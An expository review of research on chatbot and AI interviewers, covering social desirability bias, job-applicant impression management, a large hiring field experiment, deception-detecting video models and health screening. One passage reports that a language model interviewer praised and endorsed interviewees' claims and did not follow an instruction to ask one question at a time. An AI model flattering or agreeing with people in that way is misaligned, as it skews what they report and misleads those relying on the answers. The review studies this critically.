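In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance* (2018), Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues tested a chatbot's face separately from its ability to follow a conversation. They analysed the answers that 165 American students gave to a human interviewer, on an online form or in a text chat with one of four versions of a chatbot.

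The chatbot had four versions, which all began with small talk. If a student said that she liked swimming, two versions gave a relevant reply, such as "Water sports are fun. How often do you go?" The other two asked "What else do you enjoy doing?" whatever she said. One version of each kind had an animated face. After the small talk, all four asked the same questions about drinking, diet and exercise.

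| Who or what asked | Average drinks in a typical week | Average days drunk in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Chatbot with relevant replies | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot with generic replies | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Online form | 5.4 | 2.5 |

Students who had received relevant replies reported being drunk on 1.6 fewer days than those who had received generic ones (d of about 0.4). They also reported fewer drinks, but that difference could be due to chance. Their answers about diet and exercise, which are less embarrassing subjects, did not differ detectably. So a few relevant replies about hobbies apparently made students more guarded when the chatbot asked about alcohol.

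The face made no detectable difference. It was a looping animation that didn't react to what the students wrote, and Schuetzler and colleagues suggest that its design may explain the result. The faces in Lind and colleagues' experiment copied a real interviewer's movements, so they may have seemed more like someone listening.

Schuetzler and colleagues conclude that the more capable chatbot gets less accurate information, but they had no record of how much the students really drank. The figures from the online form also cast some doubt on their conclusion. Students reported about as many drunken days on the form, which has no listener, as they did to the chatbot with relevant replies. If generic replies had only removed the feeling of an audience, the figure for the chatbot that gave them should have been close to the form's. Some students may have stopped taking that chatbot seriously when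 it ignored what they said, and exaggerated for fun.

The researchers also excluded 33 of the original 198 participants for failing attention checks after the interview. If one version of the chatbot bored more people than the others, these exclusions could have made the groups less comparable.

Even to the chatbot with relevant replies, students reported nearly twice as many drunken days as they did to the human interviewer. The interviewer was a 34-year-old man in professional clothes, and the students were about 21 on average, so some were probably below the American drinking age. The students might have reported more drunken days to a fellow student.

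Language models nearly always give relevant replies, so if the result carries over to them, people may be more guarded with a modern AI interviewer than with earlier, clumsier chatbots. This would fit Rhim and colleagues' finding that people gave slightly more socially desirable answers to more conversational chatbots. But familiarity could weaken the effect, as Heyselaar argues it has for desktop computers.

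### A cheerful interviewer and a reserved one

Li and colleagues' study of 316 job applicants used two chatbots, Kaya and Albert. Kaya had a picture of a cheerful woman, used emoticons and made small talk, including a remark that romantic films made her cry. Albert had a picture of a serious man and tended to give replies such as "Understood." The researchers expected applicants to confide more in Kaya.

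Each chatbot gave applicants Paulhus's 20-statement impression management scale as part of the interview. The average score was 12.93 with Kaya and 12.68 with Albert. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the effect size d was only 0.07. The difference between the chatbots was not significant in the main analysis. Li and colleagues write that applicants were more honest with Albert, but this result doesn't support that claim.

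Applicants did score significantly higher with Albert on a second measure, meant to show how willing they were to confide. It combined three decisions about what to share with the hiring manager. In one, the chatbot told applicants what it had inferred was their biggest weakness and asked whether to share it. Applicants got the highest score if they disagreed with the chatbot but agreed to share the weakness anyway. This sounds more like obedience than self-disclosure, since applicants could score highly by letting the hiring manager read something untrue about them.

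Applicants who trusted their chatbot more also scored higher on the impression management scale. Li and colleagues suggest that people want to impress someone they trust, as they might want to impress their parents. If so, an employer that makes its AI interviewer more trustworthy could get less candid answers. But a simpler explanation may be that people who describe themselves in flattering terms also tend to be generous about others, including chatbots.

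The study can't show which of the chatbots' features mattered, because their pictures, genders and ways of talking all differed at once. The AI was both interviewer and assessor.

Suen and Hung also studied real applicants in *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*. They developed three interfaces for one-way video interviews and compared four groups. Designers had hoped to make AI interviews more acceptable by making the system more tangible, immediate or transparent. Suen and Hung found that different interfaces could raise or lower both honest and deceptive impression management, and that one could also reduce anxiety. An employer therefore can't assume a friendlier-looking interface will make applicants more honest. These results also rely on applicants' own reports.

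Outside hiring, a study by Sannon and colleagues found that people were less likely to tell a chatbot about sensitive matters, such as money worries or health problems, when it had a personality (cited in Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2020, *Tell Me About Yourself*).

### How language models behave as interviewers

Language models also tend to be agreeable, which could affect what people say. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model from mid-2025 interview 15 university students aloud about their use of AI. It had no face, and it didn't assess the students. A human researcher then asked them what the interview had been like.

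Zhang and colleagues classified all 428 of the model's turns. About 27% only acknowledged an answer, and 7% paraphrased it. Only 4.9% asked for an example or more detail. The model also often asked two or more questions at once, despite an instruction to ask one at a time, and students frequently answered only the first.

The model often praised answers and sometimes agreed with them. After one student speculated about how companies might use AI to train staff, the model replied, "Those are great examples," and then said that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes". Zhang and colleagues distinguish the praise, which encourages the student to keep talking, from the agreement, which supports a claim before the student has settled on a view. They recommend praising the effort and detail in people's answers without endorsing the claims in them.

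Five of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel watched or judged. But some put less into their answers. One said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers." Others noticed that the model kept using the same phrases, such as "wow, that's interesting", and took this to mean it wasn't really listening. They were more impressed when it rephrased their point.

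The study had no human interviewer for comparison and didn't check whether anyone told the truth. Zhang and colleagues describe their percentages as a snapshot of one version of one model. Newer models may behave quite differently. Wuttke and colleagues tried and rejected a newer model, which had the opposite fault of asking too many follow-up questions. People found even the older model they used motivating, and on average they found the conversation relaxed, pleasant and natural.

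Follow-up questions can produce more detail. Xiao and colleagues had about 600 video game players give their opinions of two game trailers, half on an ordinary online form and half to a chatbot that asked follow-up questions when an answer gave little detail. Answers to the chatbot were more informative and specific. But the players had no obvious reason to lie about a trailer, so the study can't show whether follow-up questions make lying harder.

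### Could praise encourage exaggeration?

An agreeable interviewer might lead an applicant to embellish without asking her to. Suppose the hotel applicant says that the guest shouted for half an hour, when it was five minutes. The AI interviewer replies that staying calm for so long takes real strength. She may conclude that the half hour impressed the interviewer, and make her next story more dramatic.

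A specific question could have the opposite effect. If the interviewer asks who else was on duty and what they did during that half hour, she has to invent more details and keep them consistent. The table shows both sequences and the evidence for each step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI praises the exaggerated part of a story | Zhang and colleagues saw a model endorse people's claims, but not in job interviews |
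| The applicant takes the praise as a hint about what scores well | Students took human interviewers' standard probes as hints; that AI praise works the same way is conjecture |
| She exaggerates more in her next answer | Students reported more faking when a human probed them; for AI praise, this is conjecture |
| The AI asks for a specific detail instead | Possible, but the model that Zhang and colleagues studied seldom asked for details |
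| A true story comes with more remembered detail than an invented one | Content analysis relies on this, but its scores were only weakly related to admitted invention |
| The new details contradict an earlier answer or a record | Conjecture |
| The AI or a recruiter notices the contradiction | Conjecture for AI; human observers are poor at spotting faking |

The second step in the first sequence may be the weakest. Praise is a useful hint only if the interviewer gives it selectively. An applicant who hears "wow, that's interesting" after every answer learns nothing about what the employer wants. A system that praised only dramatic stories would probably do more harm than one that praised everything, and an employer might not notice the difference without reading many transcripts.

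The two kinds of follow-up question also need separate tests. Levashina and Campion's interviewers used general prompts, which let an applicant add whatever she likes. A specific question, such as who was on duty, gives her less freedom, and an employer may be able to check the answer. Expecting such questions might deter her from inventing the story. But a fluent liar can make up a colleague's name, and an AI that treats hesitation as a sign of lying would penalise an honest applicant who hesitates because she has forgotten who was on duty three years ago.

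### When an AI asks about AI

Politeness could be a particular problem when an AI interviews people about itself. Anthropic, which develops Claude, built an interviewing tool that runs on Claude because its existing analysis of conversations couldn't show how people felt about Claude or what they did with its answers afterwards. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited Claude users to tell this interviewer how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports responses from 159 countries in 70 languages.

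This setup resembles the experiment in which people rated a computer on that same computer, except that Claude's users talked about AI in general as well as their own use of it. They had also chosen to use Claude, so probably few of them disliked it. Politeness may also be one reason why people in Liu and Yu's small study expressed more trust in AI to an AI interviewer than to a human one.

Participants did criticise AI. One said a company had laid them off to use an AI system instead, and a lawyer worried about losing the ability to read without help. These comments show that some people will complain about AI to an AI, but not whether people held back criticism of Claude itself. The huge number of participants doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct the average if everyone is slightly too kind.

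Anthropic could measure this by randomly assigning users to answer the same questions about Claude in an interview with Claude, with another company's model, or on a plain form. With tens of thousands of participants, it would detect even a small difference. Anthropic might also be able to check some answers, because it says it collects account data along with people's responses for interviews since 23 March 2026. If those data include how often someone uses Claude, researchers could compare them with what the person said. But linking responses to accounts may also make people less frank.

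Anthropic's latest study of its users, *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026), covers about 2,000 people. Their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Anthropic calls the study an early attempt at a big question. Socially desirable responding could affect a result like this whether the questions come from a person, a form or Claude. People who want to make a good impression may say that they are doing well and that they use AI deliberately rather than compulsively. If the researchers relied on people's own accounts of both, this would make the two appear linked even if neither affected the other.

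## How far can the results of an AI interview be trusted?

An employer can tolerate some exaggeration. If every applicant overstates her patience by one point, all the scores are too high but the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if some applicants exaggerate more than others.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Treat each applicant's score as the sum of three parts:

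score = true quality + inflation + error

Inflation is whatever exaggeration adds. Error covers everything else, such as an unlucky question or a tired recruiter. Suppose that the three parts are independent and that their variances, which measure how widely each one is spread, are 1 for true quality, 0.5 for inflation and 0.5 for error. The variances of independent parts add up, so the correlation between the score and true quality is

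without inflation: 1 / √(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.82

with inflation: 1 / √(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 0.71

If the employer hires the top tenth of applicants and everything follows a bell curve, the average hire is 1.43 standard deviations better than the typical applicant when there is no inflation, and 1.24 better when there is. The numbers are invented, but they give an idea of how much inflation can lower the quality of hires.

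The result also depends on who exaggerates. If weaker applicants do it more, so that inflation has a correlation of −0.4 with true quality, the score's correlation with quality drops to 0.60. If abler applicants do it more (+0.4), the score's correlation with quality is 0.80, almost as high as with no inflation. Either is possible. Weaker applicants have more to hide, but in Levashina and Campion's model, cognitive ability and job knowledge are among the factors that make people good at faking.

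An AI interviewer could make applicants less honest and still produce more accurate scores. Suppose it raises the variance of inflation from 0.5 to 0.7 but cuts the variance of error from 0.5 to 0.2 by interviewing everyone in the same way. The correlation rises slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73. Whether applicants were honest and whether the interview is valid therefore require separate evidence.

Inflating all applicants' scores equally is still a problem when an employer uses a fixed cut-off. In Goergen and colleagues' example of such a cut-off, 27% of participants would have passed only with an AI assessor. Equal inflation is also a problem when an employer directly compares the scores of applicants interviewed by an AI with those of applicants interviewed by a person.

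### Impression management that carries information

The model treats inflation as noise, which doesn't properly account for honest self-promotion. *Lights, camera, persuasion* (Harwood, 2024), a study from Saint Mary's University in Canada, tested whether impression management in an interview predicts later work performance. In the first stage, 212 people took a practice one-way video interview, with no human or AI interviewer responding to them. In the second, 168 people did two exercises that simulated a human resources worker's inbox.

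People who used more honest self-promotion did better in both the interview and the exercises. Capable people probably have more true strengths to mention, and an interviewer who never hears about them will underrate the applicant. The results for other tactics were mixed, and practice interviews and simulated inboxes differ from a real job. Still, discouraging all impression management could remove useful information as well as lies.

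*Interview Impression Management* (Law, 2021) found that both honest and deceptive interview tactics were linked to people's later behaviour and outcomes at work. An applicant's faking may therefore contain some information about how they would behave in the job, but an employer would need to know the direction of each link before using it.

### A field experiment with an AI interviewer

The largest experiment with an AI interviewer, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), measured who got hired and stayed, but didn't measure whether applicants told the truth. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an AI voice agent, a human recruiter, or a choice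 between the two.

The AI agent told applicants that a human would make the decision. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Afterwards, applicants took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter, not the AI, then assessed the interview and the test and decided whether to offer them a job.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
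|---|---|---|
| Applications assigned | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Started and were still there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Share of starters still there after a month | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The firm's recruiters had not expected this. Of those who answered a survey, nearly half predicted lower retention with the AI and only 13% predicted higher retention.

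Jabarian and Henkel report a 17% improvement in retention, which is correct when measured as a share of all applicants. But the last row, calculated from their figures, shows that people who started the job were equally likely to last a month whether an AI or a human had interviewed them. The gain came earlier, because recruiters made more offers after AI interviews and a larger share of the people who accepted an offer turned up to start (73% against 69%). According to Jabarian in Chicago Booth Review, the retention advantage lasts for up to four months. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

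They attribute the improvement to consistency. The AI covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters, and covered ten or more in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of theirs. Part of this gap exists because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement, such as living close enough. But recruiters also get tired and stray from the interview guide, and in the model above, an interviewer that avoids both reduces error.

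### Why good hires don't prove honest answers

Jabarian says in the same interview that consistency helps candidates to reveal "their true type". The hiring results are compatible with that idea, but also with many candidates lying. Suppose the hotel applicant invents the story about the drunken guest, gets the job, turns up on the first day and stays for a year. She would still count as a success.

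An applicant who falsely claims to be happy with night shifts may well quit within weeks. People who started the job were equally likely to stay a month in both groups, so the AI probably didn't cause a large increase in that kind of lie among the people hired. Lies about past achievements wouldn't necessarily make people quit early.

The recruiters' ratings are also hard to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave AI interviews an average of 2.01 and the interviews they had conducted themselves 1.90. The applicants interviewed by the AI don't seem to have been more able, since the two groups scored about the same on the analytical test and the AI group scored slightly lower on the language test (3.15 against 3.24 out of 6). The AI may have given applicants a better chance to describe their real strengths, or they may have embellished more.

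Another difference is that recruiters judged the human interviews after taking part in them, but judged the AI interviews from a recording and a transcript. Recruiters may rate an awkward conversation more kindly if they didn't sit through it. Having some recruiters judge interviews conducted by a colleague would separate this effect from the effect of the AI.

Recruiters also relied less on the interview when an AI had conducted it. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points after a human interview, but by only 4.4 points after an AI interview. The language test counted for more after an AI interview, at 13.6 points instead of 10.8. After Jabarian and Henkel adjusted for the recruiter, the job and other differences, the interview's weight fell less, from 10.0 points to 7.1. Applicants can exaggerate their work history more easily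 than their score on a grammar test, so this shift may have protected the firm from any exaggeration. The good results came from the interview, test and human decision together, so an employer who kept the AI interview but dropped the test couldn't count on them.

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. They scored slightly lower on both tests than those who picked a human, averaging 3.14 against 3.37 in language and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. Convenience may explain most of the choices, because the AI could interview people straight away, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. The choices are therefore weak evidence that lower-scoring applicants hoped to fool the AI, even though students in the Zurich coin-toss experiments who had claimed more successes preferred to report to a machine.

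*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. Entry-level call-centre work has very high turnover, and a full interview lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Candidates for senior posts have much more room to invent things in an interview, and a month on the job would reveal much less of what they invented. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the firm after the study ended.

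### Can software detect exaggeration?

If an employer could measure how much impression management inflated each applicant's score, it could subtract that amount. In *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, Suen, Hung and colleagues (2024) trained a model to attempt this measurement. They asked 121 applicants to a Taiwanese company, who had each recorded a one-way video interview, to fill in a confidential questionnaire about their honest and deceptive tactics. The model learned to predict the questionnaire scores from facial expressions and head movements. It did not use what applicants said or ask the interview questions.

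The researchers cut each video into 11 five-minute clips, each starting a minute after the one before. They randomly divided the resulting 1,331 clips into sets for training, tuning and testing. On the test clips, the model's predictions correlated with applicants' own reports at 0.89 to 0.96.

These figures almost certainly overstate how well the model detects deception. Neighbouring clips share four of their five minutes, so if the researchers split the clips into training and test sets without keeping each person's clips together, most test clips would have overlapped with training footage. The model could then do well by matching faces to questionnaire scores, without learning anything about deception.

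A second test is more informative. The model and 30 human-resources professionals assessed videos of 30 new applicants. The correlations with applicants' own reports were:

- 0.53 to 0.72 for the model, depending on the tactic;
- −0.26 to 0.15 for the professionals, who also disagreed widely with one another.

This large gap supports earlier evidence that people are bad at spotting faking. But a correlation of 0.53 among 30 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.75. The model had also learned from 121 examples of how applicants to this company fill in this questionnaire, while the professionals had to guess.

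The questionnaire is a deeper problem, because the model learned to predict what applicants admit. If the hotel applicant invents a guest and then denies it on the questionnaire, her video becomes an example of honesty. A model trained this way might learn to recognise people who are frank on questionnaires, or who look anxious. Suen and colleagues defend the self-reports by noting that applicants who admitted to more deception scored as more neurotic and less extraverted, as earlier research would predict. But they took those personality scores from another model that analyses facial expressions, so the check isn't independent.

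Even a fairly accurate detector would accuse many honest people. Suen and colleagues describe iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded system in which an animated character questioned travellers and software scored their truthfulness. In a trial with 32 volunteers, it classified about 76% of honest people and 74% of deceptive people correctly. Suppose a system with those rates assessed 1,000 job applicants, of whom 100 were lying:

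| | Flagged as deceptive | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 liars | 74 | 26 |
| 900 honest applicants | 220 | 680 |

Three-quarters of the people the system flagged would be honest. Suen and colleagues themselves advise employers to tell applicants about such a system and to use its predictions only to guide follow-up questions. That is sensible, but a recruiter who has read that an applicant is probably lying may not listen to the next answer with an open mind.

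### People missing from the results

An interview can rank only the people who take it. In Avery and colleagues' American experiment, fewer than half of the applicants asked to record their answers did so. Strong applicants dropped out too. Among the top tenth by CV score, 92% continued when there was no interview and 44% completed a recording. Among people with postgraduate degrees, the figures were 88% and 41%. The recorded interview therefore removed about half the applicants at every level. Women were also about five percentage points less likely than men to complete it.

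To find out why people left, the researchers showed job advertisements to 606 people with suitable skills and asked them to imagine being invited to either a recorded or a live interview. Those given the recorded interview thought the employer had invited a larger share of applicants (35% against 21%), which made the invitation less valuable. They also rated the process as less fair (6.64 out of 10 against 7.84). People said they were less likely to take part the larger they thought the invited share was, and the less fair they thought the process was. By Levashina and Campion's reasoning, a process that seems unfair might also encourage some of those who stay to lie.

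Some live AI interviews also end early. In the Philippines, 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% ended because of a technical failure. Jabarian and Henkel include these applicants in their figures for offers and job starts, so their comparison with human interviewers is fair. But an employer who looks only at completed interviews would miss them.

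Avery and colleagues also tested whether scores for the completed recordings predicted which applicants would find a new job or role. A commercial AI assessor, working only from transcripts, and professional recruiters scored the same set of about 1,000 interviews. A year later, the researchers checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have done so, compared with 3.9 points for a human score.

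Both relationships are weak. The AI scores alone explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14, and the human scores explained 0.6%. Finding a job depends on much besides an applicant's quality, so even a perfect measure of quality would have a correlation far below 1. Getting hired also isn't the same as working well, which is a more awkward problem. Someone who embellishes skilfully for one employer can do it for the next, so a score that partly measured skill at embellishing could also predict who finds a new job.

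The comparison does suggest where human judges go wrong. Recruiters' scores for later questions correlated above 0.8 with their score for the first one, while the AI's scores for different questions correlated at about 0.5. Recruiters' scores also drifted over the working day. An AI assessor can reduce errors like these whether or not applicants tell the truth.

### Applicants who use AI to answer

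Applicants can also have AI write or speak their answers, as some did in Sakib and colleagues' study. Jabarian and Henkel say an AI interviewer has to guard against applicants who parrot buzzwords or read from a script. Being assessed by AI may make applicants more likely to use such help, since people in Almog and colleagues' caption experiment pasted in text about twice as often when they expected ChatGPT to judge them.

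This kind of help doesn't affect a ranking in the same way as exaggeration. If everyone exaggerates by one point, the order stays the same. If everyone reads out answers from the same chatbot, strong and weak applicants start to sound alike. Suppose that the help halves the contribution of true quality to the score and leaves everything else in the model unchanged:

score = 0.5 × true quality + inflation + error

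The correlation with true quality is then

0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 0.45

compared with 0.71 without the help. The ranking gets much worse even though nobody has an advantage over anybody else. If only some applicants use a chatbot, they may also overtake better applicants who don't. And since AI evaluators favour written applications from certain AI models, an applicant's choice of chatbot might affect her score in an interview as well.

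Using AI isn't always deceptive. The hotel applicant might ask a chatbot to tidy up the true story of the angry guest, which is honest impression management. Or she might ask it to invent a story and read it aloud as her own experience. The two transcripts could look much the same. For some jobs, getting a good answer out of a chatbot is also a real qualification, though it is less useful to a receptionist dealing with an angry guest in person.

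Follow-up questions make a script less useful, but an applicant on the telephone can type them into a chatbot while she pretends to think. A supervised exercise is a better safeguard. For example, an employer could watch how an applicant deals with an actor playing an angry customer.

### Personality scores from a chatbot

Some employers want the conversation to produce a personality profile instead of a judgement of each answer. On an ordinary questionnaire, applicants can easily see that agreeing with "I am always well organised" makes them look better. They might find it harder to make a good impression when a chatbot infers their personality from replies to open questions.

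Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, tested this in Serbia and Montenegro with a chatbot built on a ChatGPT model. The chatbot asked at least 15 open questions, each about one aspect of personality, such as how organised or anxious a person was, and scored the answers. The participants were 45 candidates for two jobs at a bank and 114 professionals who weren't applying for anything. Both groups also filled in a standard personality questionnaire.

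The chatbot's scores showed less social desirability bias than the questionnaire's, but the study's design does not rule out other explanations. The researchers did not randomly assign people to be candidates, and although they matched the groups statistically, only 12 of the 114 professionals worked in banking or finance, whereas all the candidates did. More importantly, the candidates learned beforehand that the results of the psychometric tests would go into reports for the selection process. They may have tried to impress the questionnaire's readers and relaxed with the chatbot because they thought it mattered less.

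The chatbot's scores did not significantly predict people's education or job level, and the questionnaire's scores for conscientiousness and openness predicted them better. Education and job level are rough measures of career success and weak indicators of future performance, so this doesn't settle whether the chatbot's scores are useful. An earlier study of undergraduates, which Dukanovic and Krpan cite, found that a chatbot's personality scores helped to predict grades beyond what questionnaires could. But a score can be free of social desirability bias and still be invalid, as random numbers would be. In the model at the start of this section, a score with no inflation but an error variance of 2 has a correlation of only 0.58 with true quality, compared with 0.71 for the inflated score.

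People dropped out here too. The survey received 264 responses, but only 159 people finished the conversation with the chatbot.

### Hiring, surveys and health screening

In hiring, the evidence for using an AI to collect comparable answers is stronger than the evidence for believing those answers. Employers can reduce the harm from exaggeration by adding a supervised test, as the Philippine firm did with its standardised one, and by checking the few claims that would decide whether they hire someone, such as a licence or dates of employment. They should avoid using the same cut-off score for AI and human interviews until they know how the scores compare. It would also help to compare the interview scores of everyone they hire with their performance a year later. That comparison would probably understate how well the interview predicts performance, because it would leave out rejected applicants,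 but few employers have even that much evidence.

Surveys need an accurate average, not just an accurate ranking. If every respondent reports three drinks a week fewer than he has, the ranking of drinkers is still correct, but the average is three drinks too low. The older research on computers makes it reasonable to expect people to admit more to an AI interviewer than to a human one, so a survey that switches from human to AI interviewers could record a rise in heavy drinking when only the interviewer has changed. Running both kinds of interview side by side for one round, with random assignment, would show the size of this effect.

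People who drop out can still distort the results by more than the gain in candour improves them. Suppose 24 out of 100 people hang up, which is the rate in the automated voice survey that Leybzon and colleagues cite. If 19 of the remaining 76 admit to heavy drinking, the survey's estimate would be 25%. Even if all 76 told the truth, the real share among the 100 could be anything from 19% to 43%, depending on how many of the 24 drink heavily.

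*Health screening* has to be accurate for each person, but a false denial usually does more harm than a false admission. A patient who falsely denies a drinking problem may get no help, while one who admits to a problem he doesn't have usually loses only the time it takes a nurse to find out. Extra disclosure is therefore useful in a screening interview even if some of it is mistaken, provided that a person follows it up and that the answers don't reach an employer or insurer. Clinics would have to recheck any cut-off that researchers had set using paper forms or human interviewers, because franker patients will score higher without being more ill. Clinics should also check for skipped questions. In Guven and colleagues' study, only students talking to the AI skipped any. If a patient skips the question about suicidal thoughts, a clinician should call them, and the answer shouldn't be recorded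 as "no".
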